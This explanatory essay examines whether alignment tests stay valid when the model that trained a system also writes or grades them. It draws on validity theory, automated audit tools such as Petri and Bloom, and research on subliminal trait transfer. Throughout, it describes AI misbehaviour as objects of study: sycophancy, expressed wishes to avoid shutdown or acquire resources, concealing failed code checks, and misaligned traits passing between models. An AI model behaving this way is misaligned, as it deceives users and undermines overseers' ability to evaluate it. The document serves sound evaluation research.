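# Validity of alignment tests written by the model that trained the system under test

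## How one model comes to train another and to write its tests

An alignment test is a set of questions or staged situations that researchers use to check whether an AI model behaves as people intend, for example whether it tells the truth when a lie would please, or stays within the permissions its operator gave it. Developers run these tests before releasing a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Language models now write many of the tests and also produce some of the training data for newer models. Sometimes one model does both for the same system. If that system then scores well, it may be well aligned, or the test may cover the same situations as its training, with the same mistakes about what good behaviour in them would be. Deciding between these explanations is a question of validity, which psychologists and educational testers define as the degree to which evidence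 supports a stated interpretation or use of a score.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that stays honest under pressure. The developer asks a capable model, the teacher, to write 20,000 training dialogues. In one, a user shows the assistant a weak business plan and hopes for praise. In another, the assistant has written some code and must admit to a hurried manager that the code fails its checks. The teacher writes an honest reply in each. The developer trains a second model, the student, on the dialogues, then asks the same teacher for 1,000 test items on honesty and the rules for marking them. The student passes 960, and the developer wants to announce that the student is honest. The figures are invented, but every step has a counterpart in current practice.

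### From teacher to student

The simplest way for one model to train another is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The teacher answers many prompts, and the developer adjusts the student until its answers resemble the teacher's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Preference Leakage*. They had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B) answer the same 30,000 prompts from a public collection. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, which produced six students, each with a known teacher. Such a student picks up the teacher's wording, format and style as well as the content of its answers.

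In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the teacher doesn't have to write any example answers. The student produces several responses to a prompt, the teacher grades them or picks the better one, and training makes the favoured kind of response more likely. Developers often add a reward model, which learns to predict the teacher's preferences and then grades responses in bulk. A student trained this way to be honest might never see a sentence the teacher wrote, but its training would still push it towards whatever the teacher rated as honest.

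In training from written principles, people first write a document describing how the model should behave. The teacher then applies it to particular cases, either by criticising a draft answer against a principle and rewriting it, or by selecting which of two answers fits the principle better. The rewritten answers are used for fine-tuning, and the selections are used as feedback for reinforcement learning. People choose the principles, but the teacher determines how they apply in each case, such as what "be honest" requires when a user hopes for praise of a weak business plan.

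It is hard to tell from outside how much commercial developers rely on each route. Li and colleagues remark that most language models come without any disclosure of their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with the model in May, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but does not name those models. The company adds that later stages of training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. In June, Anthropic used the same phrase about synthetic data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he saw no meaningful change in the training section when the 5.2 versions came out in November. Outside readers therefore know that the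 recent Claude models were trained partly on other models' output, but not which models produced it or how much of it concerned alignment.

*Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Anthropic left Claude to train other models against ten categories of alignment failure. Claude searched the literature and proposed both methods and data. For all ten categories, it found fixes that raised scores on the target benchmarks without loss of capability. The tests for privacy violations were three public benchmarks built by other researchers, so in that case Claude directed the training but did not write the tests. The teacher need not be the stronger model. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for good ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

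### What a suite consists of

An item is one test question or scenario together with the rule for scoring the response. For some items the rule is an answer key, which records the response that counts as correct or aligned. One of the 1,000 honesty items might be a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant would tell a colleague that it had run some checks when it had not, with "no" as the key. Other items call for a free reply, which a judge scores against a description of what to look for. The judge is a person or, more often, a model. The suite is the whole set of items whose combined score the developer reports. When people say that a model "wrote the test", they may mean that it wrote the questions, supplied the key, or scored the replies, and it may well have done all three.

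Ability is easier to test than alignment. Testers can check some answers, such as the product of two large numbers, without relying on anyone's opinion, and a model that solves a hard problem once, without help, has shown that it can. Alignment is how a model tends to behave across many situations, including those where bad behaviour would benefit it, so even a hundred honest answers to nearly the same question are weak evidence of it.

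In a study of whistleblowing, Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Whether a model tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders depended heavily on how much independence its instructions gave it and on whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average whistleblowing score of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 0.25 in the original scenario and below 0.05 when the instructions no longer granted independence, and neither score is a better measure of GPT-5's tendency to blow the whistle than the other.

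The same study shows why alignment tests often lack an agreed answer key. Anthropic holds that a model reporting a crime could in principle prevent serious harm, but that such reporting is not generally appropriate for current systems, which often see partial information and misread it. Some models, for example, tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Another developer could defend the opposite answer for some of the study's scenarios. Anyone who writes alignment test items must take a position on such questions, and when a model writes them, the test reflects the model's position unless someone checks it.

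### Model-written items

Until a few years ago, researchers mostly paid crowdworkers to write test items, which was slow and expensive, or used existing data. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used language models instead. A person describes the behaviour to be tested, a model writes many candidate items with their labels, and a model then discards the doubtful ones. The human effort varied. For the simplest sets, the researchers just told a model to write yes/no questions. For the most elaborate, they used several stages of generation and filtering to produce Winogender schemas. These are sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and so expose gender bias.

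They produced 154 datasets this way. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than they agreed with the labels of comparable human-written datasets, though later critics found faults in a number of the items. The items also revealed undesirable behaviour, which counts in favour of the method. Larger models were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion (sycophancy) and expressed more desire to acquire resources. More training on human feedback made models express stronger political views and a greater wish to avoid being shut down. However, agreement on labels is evidence only about individual items, because a crowdworker checking a question and its label can't notice questions the model never wrote.

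### Automated audits

A test with a fixed list of questions leaves no way to follow up on an evasive answer. Current tools give the model that runs the test a more active role. The best documented is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral.

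A Petri audit uses three models: an auditor, a target (the system under test) and a judge. The audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario in ordinary language. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed tells the auditor to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode without knowing it, and to try to get the target to go along with destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's background instructions and an opening message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. The target sees both of these and any tools the auditor has declared, but not the seed. It replies, the auditor writes the next message, and so on. If the target tries to use a tool, the auditor makes up the result.

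The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor may go back and try a softer approach, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings. Only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. When the conversation ends, the judge reads the complete transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, such as sycophancy or deception, giving written reasons. The default list has more than 35 dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. The judge also rates the audit itself, for instance on whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, and Meridian Labs advises users to check those ratings before trusting the rest.

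People write the seeds for Petri's tests. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), they brainstorm widely, draft seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. The auditor then turns each seed, a few sentences long, into a whole conversation, and the judge scores it. For the results published with that version, two auditors (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour at all, which is largely arbitrary. Anthropic had already conceded at the first release that using current AI systems as auditors fundamentally limits the tests. Realism is a separate difficulty, although Kissane,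 MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, improved it considerably by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

Bloom, a companion tool that is now part of Petri, leaves more of the work to the model. A researcher supplies a description of one behaviour and, if desired, some example transcripts (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A model then works out in detail what the description means (the understanding stage), invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out (ideation), plays the user and the tools in each scenario (rollout), and scores the transcripts (judgment). The usual result is an elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Bloom is meant to measure how often a known behaviour occurs, whereas Petri suits the search for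 unexpected behaviour.

Nobody knows the true rate of a behaviour in an ordinary model, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models that they had instructed to show one of ten odd traits. Bloom distinguished these from uninstructed models for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which was about as common in the uninstructed model. This is good evidence that Bloom finds a trait that someone has described to it, but weaker evidence about traits that nobody thought to describe. Gupta and colleagues also compared model judges' scores with human scores for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though they note that it probably had an advantage because they had refined the judging prompts partly in response to its errors.

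Their other finding, that a test changes when a different model produces it, matters more for the honesty suite. When they had different models write political scenarios from one definition of bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones and Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant. When they kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that acted them out, GPT-5 hardly brought out one planted trait, a steadily rising pep. With GPT-5, the model instructed to show the trait scored about one point apart from the ordinary model, compared with about six points with other models. A thousand honesty items from one teacher are a sample of that teacher's version of an honesty test.

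### Four relations between author and test-taker

The model that writes or marks a test can have four different relationships to the model that takes it, and discussions of AI testing AI tend not to distinguish them.

A model may test itself. In the Petri 2.0 results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both judges and targets, so each scored its own conversations, though two other judges scored the same transcripts. When the same model writes and takes a test, it brings any misunderstanding of honesty to both tasks.

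A teacher may test its student, as in the honesty example. The two can come from different companies and have different designs, but they are linked by the training material. Li and colleagues studied part of this situation when they had the three teachers judge one another's students. In four of the six pairings, the judges clearly favoured their own students. The questions came from existing benchmarks of general helpfulness, so the experiment does not show what happens when the teacher also writes the questions, or when the test is about alignment.

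A model may also test a later model from its own family. For the main behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic started from about 1,300 scenario descriptions, largely handwritten, and used Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 without safeguards to act them out. Models in the same family usually share a basic design and much of their early training data, but an older model has not necessarily helped train a newer one. One or both of these testers may have helped train Opus 4.8, but readers of the system card cannot tell, because Anthropic does not name the models that generated the synthetic training data.

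The remaining possibility is an unrelated author, such as GPT-5.1 auditing a Claude model. It is harder than it looks to be sure that an author is unrelated. Li and colleagues built their students from versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not been trained to follow instructions, because the finished versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. They also count a judge as related to the teacher if either was fine-tuned from the other or trained on the other's outputs, or if both belong to the same family. By that standard, the suite in the honesty example still has a related author if the developer has the teacher's successor, or a small model fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, write the 1,000 items.

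## Stating what a score on the suite is meant to show

The developer in the honesty example has one result, 960 passes on 1,000 items, and could use it to support several claims. It could report that the student usually answers the teacher's questions in the way the teacher marks as honest. It could say that this month's version of the student is more honest than last month's, or than a competitor's model. Or it could say simply that the student is honest, which customers would take to mean that it won't deceive them at work. The 960 passes nearly prove the first claim but are weak evidence that the student won't deceive customers.

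Most specialists in testing hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, defines it this way. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, quotes this definition but adds that no definition satisfies everyone. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) had already written in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." So before collecting any evidence, the developer has to write down which inference it wants to make.

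Makers of AI tests often define loosely what a score is meant to show. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks with a scoring method) from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the total and often tested properties, such as harmlessness, that people define in different ways.

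Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of validity, and authors could meet this generous standard by suggesting that their design better captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Language models generated at least some of the material in 31.2% of the benchmarks. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (mean kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They also describe conference papers, mostly about abilities, rather than the audits that developers run before a release.

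### Predictions that should hold if the suite measures honesty

An employer can check a hiring test by comparing scores with how well people later do the job. Anxiety and honesty have no comparable standard that everyone accepts. For properties like these, Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the tester write down what the property should and should not be related to, then check those predictions against data. The predicted relations, which they called a nomological network, give the property its meaning.

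In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, as one would expect of anxiety, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should matter if the test measured ambition.

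A network for the honesty suite might predict that students with higher scores more often admit to failed checks in real coding work. It might also predict that scores fall when the developer retrains a student to flatter users, and that scores are only weakly related to how closely a student's phrasing resembles the teacher's. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to predictions about similar ones. By that standard, a high correlation with another honesty suite from the same teacher adds little evidence, because any oddity in the teacher's idea of honesty would affect both suites.

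They also discuss coaching, which is close to what the 20,000 training dialogues do. A test can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but it is a poor one if coaching improves only the score. The developer therefore needs to know whether the training that raised the student's score on the suite also made it more honest elsewhere, which more items from the teacher can't show.

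The irrelevant part of a score can sometimes be quantified. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. A developer could try the same calculation on thirty models. If the suite score correlated 0.50 with resemblance to the teacher's phrasing, a quarter of the variation would seem irrelevant to honesty. But the calculation works only if resemblance and honesty are unrelated among those models, which is doubtful here because the developer trained its student to copy the teacher in order to make it honest.

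A failed prediction also has several possible explanations. The test may not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl nevertheless put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it in practice. Until the evidence is in, they write, a user has no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on the test and should treat scores as suggestions to confirm by other means. Publishing a model's weights is a clear example of a terminal decision, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

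All this requires people to agree on the network. One person may think it honest for the assistant to stay tactfully silent about a weak business plan, while another thinks it dishonest. The same evidence may then persuade one of them that the suite measures honesty and the other that it does not. The teacher's marking rules already reflect a position on such points, so the developer has to read them and state its own.

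### Familiar material and missing material

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined the kinds of evidence for validity into a single framework, at length in 1989 and more briefly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He named two main threats to any interpretation of a score. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, the property it is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to that property. A suite can easily have both faults. An honesty suite would underrepresent its construct if it had no items about the assistant's own mistakes, and its scores would have irrelevant variance if it rewarded phrasing typical of the teacher.

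Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam uses difficult English, or too easy for others. In Messick's example, some musicians in a sight-reading exercise already know the piece, so playing it well reveals little about how they read music. The same problem arises with a student fine-tuned on the teacher's dialogues, even if it has never seen the exact items, because it has been trained on the way this teacher portrays a user who wants praise and the sort of reply this teacher tends to favor.

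Deciding what counts as irrelevant can be hard. To be honest under pressure, a model has to notice that a user is fishing for praise, so skill at noticing seems to be part of honesty. But a student might recognise only the cues this teacher uses, such as a user who mentions having already resigned from a job to start the business, and then its skill would help much more on the suite than with real users. Messick says that whether a source of variation should be treated as part of the property depends on the evidence and arguments for doing so. The developer could have other people reword some items and check whether the student still notices that the user is fishing for praise.

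Messick's account also covers the consequences of using a test, though not every bad consequence counts against validity. Suppose the developer releases the student and it deceives patients about their medical test results, a problem the suite missed because it had no medical items. This harm comes from underrepresentation and shows that the developer read too much into the score. If the student is instead honest and people are harmed by acting on accurate but unwelcome answers, the harm raises a policy question for the developer but gives no reason to think the suite mismeasured honesty.

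### Whether honesty causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity theory is too complicated. Under its simpler definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test, and correlations with other measures are at most evidence of it.

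A score on the honesty suite measures honesty only if the student has some trait that deserves the name and changing that trait changes the score. The developer can test this by training or instructing copies of the student to be more or less honest, then checking whether the suite ranks them correctly. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way on models with planted traits. If the teacher wrote the suite, the teacher should not also plant the dishonesty, because a suite that detects the lies its author thought of may still miss others.

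The causal definition is stricter than the others about what must exist, but more lenient in that it doesn't require honesty to be the only cause of the score. A suite could therefore meet the definition and still be too easy for the models its author trained, so the developer would have to measure that advantage separately.

The deeper disagreement is about whether validity includes the decision to act on a score. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions: whether a test measures what testers intend, whether there is enough evidence for an interpretation, and whether anyone should act on the result. They think it is a mistake to combine the answers into one judgement, because a good purpose can't make up for a poor measurement. They argue that it is a scientific claim that a thermometer measures temperature, whereas hiring people by IQ score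 needs a moral and political justification. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also wants to keep support for a score's meaning separate from support for its use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, by contrast, defends the *Standards* for joining interpretation and use. A developer doesn't have to settle what "validity" covers, but before a release it still has to answer both what the score means and whether to act on it. The commercial benefits of releasing the student are not evidence about whether it is honest.

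### Whether to begin with a network or an argument

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument. The tester writes out every inference between the test-taker's responses and the final decision, with the assumptions behind each, and then investigates whether those assumptions are true. More ambitious claims need longer arguments and more evidence. If a necessary assumption is false, the proposed interpretation fails, even if the evidence for the rest of the argument is good.

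In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) thinks Cronbach and Meehl's approach suits language models better. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers, but have not shown a robust match between such mechanisms and broad abilities. He also objects that Kane and Messick examine what people infer from a score but give little help in saying what the score measures.

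His alternative has four steps. Researchers first define a network, for example by adopting an established psychological theory of how reasoning relates to memory and other abilities. They then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that it samples the task well, agrees with other benchmarks of that task and predicts real outcomes where it is supposed to. Next they test whether scores for different abilities correlate as the network predicts. If the scores don't, the researchers revise the benchmarks or the network. This process is more practical with models than with people because a tester can give the same model many tests.

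His strongest point is that an argument can be tidy and still leave the property undefined. A developer could defend every inference about its "honesty score" without deciding whether honesty includes volunteering bad news. Messick had raised a related worry, that a written-out argument may be incomplete or miss the point. Kane's earlier paper, from 1992, examined seven assumptions about a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noted that none of them concerned the total score, which lets students make up for weakness in some algebra skills with strength in others. The honesty suite has the same weakness. If all 40 failures came from the 50 items in which the assistant must admit its own mistake, it would still score 96% while failing four out of five of those items.

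A defender of Kane could fairly reply, though, that Freiesleben is writing about abilities such as reasoning, for which psychologists have spent decades working out a network. Nobody has a comparable network for honesty in language models, so a developer would have to invent one. Checks against it could also succeed for the wrong reason. If one teacher wrote the suites for honesty, flattery and concealment, its students might do well on all of them because they had learned its style, and the scores would correlate as the network predicted. Kane's method requires the developer to state, as an assumption that needs defending, that the teacher's items are a fair sample of the situations the developer cares about.

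The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Freiesleben accepts that the network approach would benefit from Kane's when the legal or ethical implications of scores are considered, as they are when a developer uses an alignment test to decide on a release. He also notes that Kane thinks claims about theoretical properties typically need a network. For a release decision, it therefore makes sense to start with the argument and use a network to define "honest" within it.

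### The developer's argument, written out

For the honesty example, the argument has four inferences:

1. The student's reply to an item was honest, because the marking rule passed it.
2. The student would pass about 96% of all similar items, because it passed 960 of these 1,000.
3. The student will be about as honest with real users as it is on such items.
4. The student is honest enough to release.

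Kane calls the step from response to score "scoring". It assumes that the marking rules separate honest replies from dishonest ones. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's method, testers normally support this assumption by explaining how they chose the wording and scoring options and how they selected and trained the markers. In the example, the teacher did all of this choosing and training. Suppose it counts it as honest to tell the hurried manager that the code "mostly works" when two of its checks fail. It wrote training replies to that standard and will now pass similar replies from the student. To find such errors, people who disagree with the teacher on some points need to read a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

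Generalisation means inferring the student's pass rate on all similar items from its pass rate on these 1,000, which assumes that the suite is a fair sample. If the items were independent random draws, ordinary statistics would put the pass rate on all such items between about 95 and 97%. If they were variations on 50 scenarios, and the student behaved the same way in every variation of a scenario, the margin would widen to about five percentage points either way.

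But the more serious doubt is what the items sample. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, describes Kane's "universe of generalisation" as the range of tasks the assessment might reasonably have included. In a school exam, the syllabus fixes that range. Without a syllabus, the range is whatever this teacher tends to write when asked for honesty items, and a larger suite only gives a more precise estimate of how the student does on items of that kind.

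To infer behaviour in use from performance on similar items, the developer has to assume that the student treats a real request as it treats a test item. Kane calls this inference extrapolation. The assumption is doubtful here because the teacher wrote the pressure into both the training dialogues and the test. The managers it writes may say plainly that they are in a hurry and would rather not hear about failed checks, while a real manager may ask for a status update at the end of a long thread about something else and never mention the checks. The student could have learned to be candid only when a conversation looks like the teacher's dialogues, and the suite would not distinguish this from general honesty.

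To decide whether to release the student, the developer has to judge how much dishonesty is tolerable, which depends on how the student will be used and who would be harmed. The developer also assumes that the test can catch faults that training missed. Suppose training leaves a tenth of the student's original faults in place, and the test misses a tenth of those, independently of the training. Then one original fault in a hundred gets through. If the test misses exactly the faults that training left, one in ten gets through and the test has added nothing. When the same teacher supplied both the training and the test, the developer needs evidence that the two miss different faults before counting the test as a separate reason to release.

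### What each kind of claim requires

If the developer only wants to find failures, it doesn't need the whole argument. It can read the 40 replies that the suite marked as dishonest. A reply that plainly deceives the manager is a real failure whoever wrote the item, and a human reader can tell if the marking rule was wrong. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about the other 960 items or about situations outside the suite. This is the safest use of a teacher-written suite, although a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because a fault that teacher and student share may produce no failures.

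Comparing two checkpoints, which are saved versions of one student from different stages of its training, also requires that any flaw in the suite, such as being too easy or too narrow, affect both versions equally. That is plausible if the developer changed something unconnected with the teacher in between, but doubtful if the developer added another 10,000 of the teacher's dialogues, because the later version will then have picked up more of the teacher's habits, besides perhaps becoming more honest. The developer should also count both the items that improved and the items that got worse. A rise from 950 to 960 passes is convincing if ten items improved and none got worse. If 40 improved and 30 got worse, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four.

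To compare students of different teachers, a suite needs items and marking that favour neither student. If one of the teachers wrote the suite, there is reason to suspect that it favours that teacher's student, because the judges in Li and colleagues' study favoured their own students. A result of 960 against 930 could mean that the developer's student is more honest, or only that it is more used to the suite's author. Adding items from the same teacher won't help, since they would carry the same advantage. To tell which student is more honest, the developer would first need to estimate that advantage using suites by several authors and students of several teachers.

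Claiming that a failure is absent requires the most evidence, and people usually understand a developer to be claiming this when it says that its model is honest. Every inference from the score to behaviour in use has to hold, and the sample has to include the situations in which the failure would occur. Even if the student had passed all 1,000 items, and the items were independent random draws from real use with correct marking, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. That limit applies only to situations that had a chance of entering the suite, so it doesn't cover a kind of dishonesty that the teacher never writes about.

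## Tracing how the teacher's faults reach both the student and the test

In the honesty example, the same teacher wrote both the 20,000 training dialogues and the 1,000 test items, so a gap in what it writes about can harm both the training and the test. To find where this could happen, the developer can draw up a record of origin, which lists who or what supplied each part of the training and each part of the suite. If the same source supplied parts of both, one mistake by that source could give the student a fault and also keep the test from detecting it.

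| Part | Training | Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "honest" | Teacher's reading of a short request | Teacher's reading of a short request |
| Choice of situations | Teacher | Teacher |
| Wording of each scene | Teacher | Teacher |
| Verdict on what is honest | Teacher's example replies | Teacher's marking rules |
| Scoring of the student's replies | None | Teacher |

A real record usually needs more rows, because other models often rewrite, filter or score the data. Tang and Yen (*Imprinting*, 2026) found that having another model rewrite a teacher's answers did not remove the teacher's influence on the student, and could add the rewriter's own. The record should also name the base models of the teacher and student, since some faults seem to pass mainly between models with a common origin.

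What the teacher saw when it wrote the test items also matters. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs, kept those with hard-to-find faults, and then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. A developer who pastes training dialogues into the request for test items may cause a similar problem.

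### Missing topics, mistaken norms and repeated scenes

Suppose the assistant finishes a job and leaves a note for another AI agent that will continue the work, but the note doesn't mention that one step failed. If the teacher writes a scene like this only once in 10,000 attempts, the training dialogues will contain about two of them, which is probably too few to teach the student much. There is about a 90% chance that the suite will contain none. This may happen even though the teacher knows that the note should mention the failed step.

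Training on model-written text can widen such gaps. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Xie and Hu describe how common patterns become more common and rare ones fade when models train repeatedly on model output. Settings that make a model's writing less random speed this up. Most of this research concerns several rounds of training, so a single step from teacher to student should do less harm. However, the teacher may also have learned from earlier models' text.

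A mistaken norm works differently because the teacher covers the topic but judges it wrongly, as with the teacher that accepted "mostly works" for code with two failed checks. A teacher might likewise write both training replies and marking rules on the view that a used-car dealer's assistant is honest if it doesn't mention a rebuilt gearbox unless the buyer asks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the same kind of problem in ability tests by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. This method marked wrong answers as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever the key was wrong. By the same logic, a student that is more honest than its teacher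 could lose marks for volunteering the news about the gearbox.

Training prompts and test items can also overlap. If the developer twice asks the teacher to invent a user who wants praise, it may produce a bakery owner with the same unrealistic sales forecast both times, and the student can then pass by repeating a reply it has learned. Overlap in the type of task may also matter, even when the details differ. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that when models picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training data, it carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. If good behaviour follows the same pattern, which the study did not test, a test made up of requests to review a plan would overrate a student trained on reviewing plans, even if every plan was new.

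### Traits that travel through unrelated data

The problems so far have come from data about honesty, but a teacher can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter instructs a teacher to love cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers, and a student trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

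Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Traits, including misaligned behaviour, could pass through computer code and step-by-step reasoning as well as through numbers. But the teacher and student had to be made from the same base model, or at least behave very similarly. If the honesty teacher and its student had the same base, the teacher might pass on a tendency to flatter through arithmetic exercises that nobody would think to list as honesty data.

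Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. A higher rank makes the addition larger. Before training, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the student's background instructions differed between training and testing.

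Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) also found the effect only with such small additions, but they see this as part of how it works. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The instruction to love cats had nearly the same effect inside the teacher as adding such a vector, and training on the numbers the teacher generated gave the student a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. Undoing this change in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Their account also explains why a shared base matters, since different models represent the same concept with different directions.

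*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports evidence against LoRA being the whole explanation. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the instruction that best accounted for a set of training data, and sometimes recovered the teacher's trait from data that had left the student unchanged. They then produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, for instance by training only the part of the student that converts text into numbers. So a student that fails to pick up a trait under one training method might still pick it up from the same data under another.

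The trait that reaches the student may differ slightly from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared how strongly training raised each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer, and in 56.4% a closely related one did. A teacher told to prefer emerald could produce a student whose preference for green rose more than its preference for emerald. A developer who knows that the teacher flatters users should therefore also check the student for related faults, such as giving in too easily when a user objects.

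A student can also inherit a trait from models further back than its immediate teacher. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to prefer owls, then built chains of ten successors. Each successor was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The successors mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers after one step and in 21.1% at the tenth. When the researchers removed the default background instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although measurements of their internal activity still showed the shift. The rates come from only three chains, two of which the researchers chose partly because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. Still, the results are a reason to record the teacher's own teachers and to test the student with the instructions it will have in use.

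### Transfer between different models and through scores

A teacher's traits can pass to a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people for a business goal and another to avoid it. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to the same set of questions. They then trained students from other base models on these answers and tested them in scenarios where an agent must choose between its goal and people's safety. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

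This is closer to the honesty example than to a fondness for owls, because the data were ordinary and the trait matters for safety. But the effect was uneven. Granite hardly changed when the teacher was a Mistral model, and tests of whether students refuse harmful requests showed no consistent difference. The researchers also created the teachers' dispositions deliberately.

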